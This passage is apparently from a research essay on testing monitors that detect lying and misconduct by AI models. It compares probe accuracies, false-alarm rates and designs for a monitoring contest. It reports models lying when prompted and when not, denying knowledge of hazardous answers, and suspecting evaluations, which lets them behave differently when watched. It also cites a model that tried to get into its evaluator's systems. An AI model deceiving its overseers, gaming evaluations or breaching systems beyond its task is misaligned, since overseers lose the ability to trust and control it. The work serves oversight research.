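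That is about the best label for a lie that researchers can get, but the method is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To prove what a model believes, researchers must catch it out somewhere, so the test contains only lies that somebody can already catch. Here the proof came from the model's written reasoning, and the monitor that read this reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. The three monitors that relied on activations or on the probabilities of the model's answers scored between 50% and 65%.

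### Lies made to order

Most lies in these datasets exist because somebody asked for them. The practice data for Aletheia's Quest included the claim that Somalia is "a delicious type of pasta". A monitor trained on such material may do badly on a model that lies without being asked to.

Liars' Bench contains both kinds. Al Zami and colleagues list the AUROCs of its standard probe on one model, Llama 3.3 70B:

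| What the model does | Did the prompt encourage lying? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the opposite of its usual self-description, in a game | Yes | 100% |
| States falsehoods on instruction | Yes | 95% |
| Lies about insider trading | Yes | 93% |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | No | 41% |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | No | 12% |

The split depends on which layer the probe reads. A probe trained the same way on a middle layer got 94% on the denials of knowledge and only 34% on insider trading. EleutherAI found the same instability, with all five of its probes ranking lies below honest replies on at least one dataset. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes detectors trained on models' own lies in half of 12 settings and tested on the rest. They reached an AUROC of 95% on the kinds of lie they were trained on and 70% to 75% on new kinds. For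 Cooney and colleagues' three weaker monitors, the typical balanced accuracy was 81% to 85% on lies that models were instructed to tell, compared with 50% to 65% on lies they were trained to tell.

Staging also leaves shortcuts for detectors, as silence did in speech. In the last row of the table, nearly all the lies deny knowledge and most of the honest replies do not, so sorting replies by this feature alone gives an AUROC of 91.6%. One of Al Zami and colleagues' own detectors did much the same, flagging 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but almost none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge.

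Giving honest and deceptive examples the same wording does not remove every shortcut a monitor can use. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that a model always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the same polite "I don't know" to all of them. Three judge models still separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 66% to 76%. They seem to have used their own knowledge, because whether a small judge could answer a question itself predicted the label with an AUROC of about 82%. A judge's own knowledge is useful evidence on easy trivia, but it doesn't help when only the model being judged knows the answer.

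Recent models often suspect that a scenario is staged, which further complicates a contest. AISI reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Scenarios built to tempt a model probably look more artificial than routine office work, so suspicion may be more common in harmful transcripts than in harmless ones. A probe could then score well by detecting suspicion, but it would stop flagging misbehaviour in real use, where the model has nothing to be suspicious of. A suspicious model may also behave well, which leaves the organiser with fewer examples of unprompted misbehaviour.

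Such misdeeds do occur. AISI built a monitor for cheating in its own evaluations and checked it against cases that people had found by hand. In one case, a misconfiguration had made a cybersecurity task impossible, and the model, without being told to cheat, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The organiser of a monitoring contest should want transcripts like that one for the same reason that real replay was valuable to ASVspoof.

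### One harmful transcript in 10,000

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, a tenth of the rate of forged calls in the earlier bank example, and a monitor again misclassifies 1% of the harmful transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million transcripts, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 100 is real.

In general, with π for the share of harmful transcripts, T for the share of those that the monitor catches and F for its false-alarm rate:

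share of alarms that are real = πT ÷ [πT + (1 − π)F]

Because π is tiny, F matters far more than T:

| Harmful transcripts caught (T) | False-alarm rate (F) | Caught per million | False alarms per million | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 1 in 21 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 1 in 3 |

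The monitor in the last row misses half the harm, but many companies would still prefer it to the one in the first row, whose alarms nobody would keep reading.

A contest could rank monitors by the share of harmful transcripts they catch at a fixed false-alarm rate, set by how many false alarms staff can read. If a company handles N transcripts a day, nearly all of them harmless, and its staff can read B false alarms a day, the rate can be at most about B/N. With 100,000 transcripts and 100 false alarms, that is 0.1%.

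AUROC is a poor substitute because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including those too high for practical use. The middle-layer probe with an AUROC of 94% on denials of knowledge caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. When Al Zami and colleagues instead set each dataset's threshold to flag 1% of its honest replies, the best of six detectors caught 47% of the lies on one model and 3% on another. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the figure was 73.2%.

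Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless material. The ten hidden datasets of Aletheia's Quest together had about 1,200 honest replies, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about one of them. With 10,000 harmless transcripts it would flag about ten, give or take three by chance, and with 100,000 about 100, give or take ten. A few hundred harmful transcripts are enough, and they need not be rare in the test, since T and F come from separate groups and the formula combines them afterwards.

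### A design for the next contest

The organiser can avoid much of the labelling problem by ranking monitors by how well they detect what a model did. A program can check whether an agent deleted the logs, or reported that the tests passed when they had failed. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two aims for detectors, and this ranking suits the more modest one, where a detector is one auditing tool among several and needs only to help catch bad behaviour. The more ambitious aim is to make firm claims about what a model believes, which requires belief labels and belongs in a separate track.

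The main track could use these groups:

| Group | Transcripts | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 100,000 | Presumed harmless; people read whatever an entry flags |
| Told to misbehave, and did | 300 | A program checks the action |
| Told to misbehave, and did not | 300 | The same program |
| Tempted without instructions, and misbehaved | 300 | The same program |
| Tempted without instructions, and behaved | 300 | The same program |
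| Incidents from real use | As many as exist | Two people who have seen no monitor's scores |

The groups that behaved serve the same purpose as clean models put through a trojan's training procedure. A monitor that flags them has learned to recognise the set-up rather than misbehaviour. EleutherAI trained its own probe on a similar contrast, using models that lied when told to and models that stayed honest under the same instruction.

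The organiser would set each entry's threshold so that it flags one in 1,000 transcripts from a separate pool of ordinary work, and would then keep that threshold fixed. The organiser would rank entries only on misconduct that nobody had told the agent to commit, and report results on instructed misconduct alongside. The false-alarm rate on the hidden transcripts of ordinary work would show whether the threshold still gave the intended rate, and an entry that flagged more than two in 1,000 of them would not be ranked. Some of these transcripts should include harmless oddities, such as an agent that switches languages halfway through, because a monitor can easily mistake unusual behaviour for misconduct.

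Reading the flagged transcripts is manageable, since thirty entries with about 100 flags each produce at most about 3,000 to read, and many will overlap. Computing time is the tighter limit. At the pace that Aletheia's Quest allowed, 100,000 transcripts would take 125 hours per entry, so the organiser might run the full set only for the ten leading entries, or cut the time limit, which would favour probes.

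Monitors that see a model's written reasoning need their own ranking. When Al Zami and colleagues let one of their detectors read the reasoning as well as the reply, its average AUROC on the hidden datasets rose from 70.5% to 79.9%, moving it from 11th place to third. Monitors that use a model's activations need a separate ranking too. *SynthDeception* (2026) reports that, in simulated sabotage tests, the probes from *Telling FIBS* can beat leading models that read only an agent's actions. Organisers should also report results separately for each monitored model, as Stanford AIMS does with its Brier scores, which average the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome.

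To limit the effect of suspicion, the organiser can count how often the reasoning in each group mentions a possible test, and drop transcripts until the rates match. This is the weakest part of the plan because a model's suspicion may not appear in its written reasoning, and if it appears nearly every time, there will be few transcripts without it to compare.

Aletheia's Quest tried independent data teams, sealed runs and hidden datasets, and they worked well enough to copy. It did not try ranking at a fixed false-alarm rate, a large pool of ordinary work or matching for suspicion, so those remain proposals. The group of real incidents is the most valuable and the hardest to fill. Companies may not want to share such transcripts. The known cases are also mostly ones that some monitor or reader has already caught, which is why AISI treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds.
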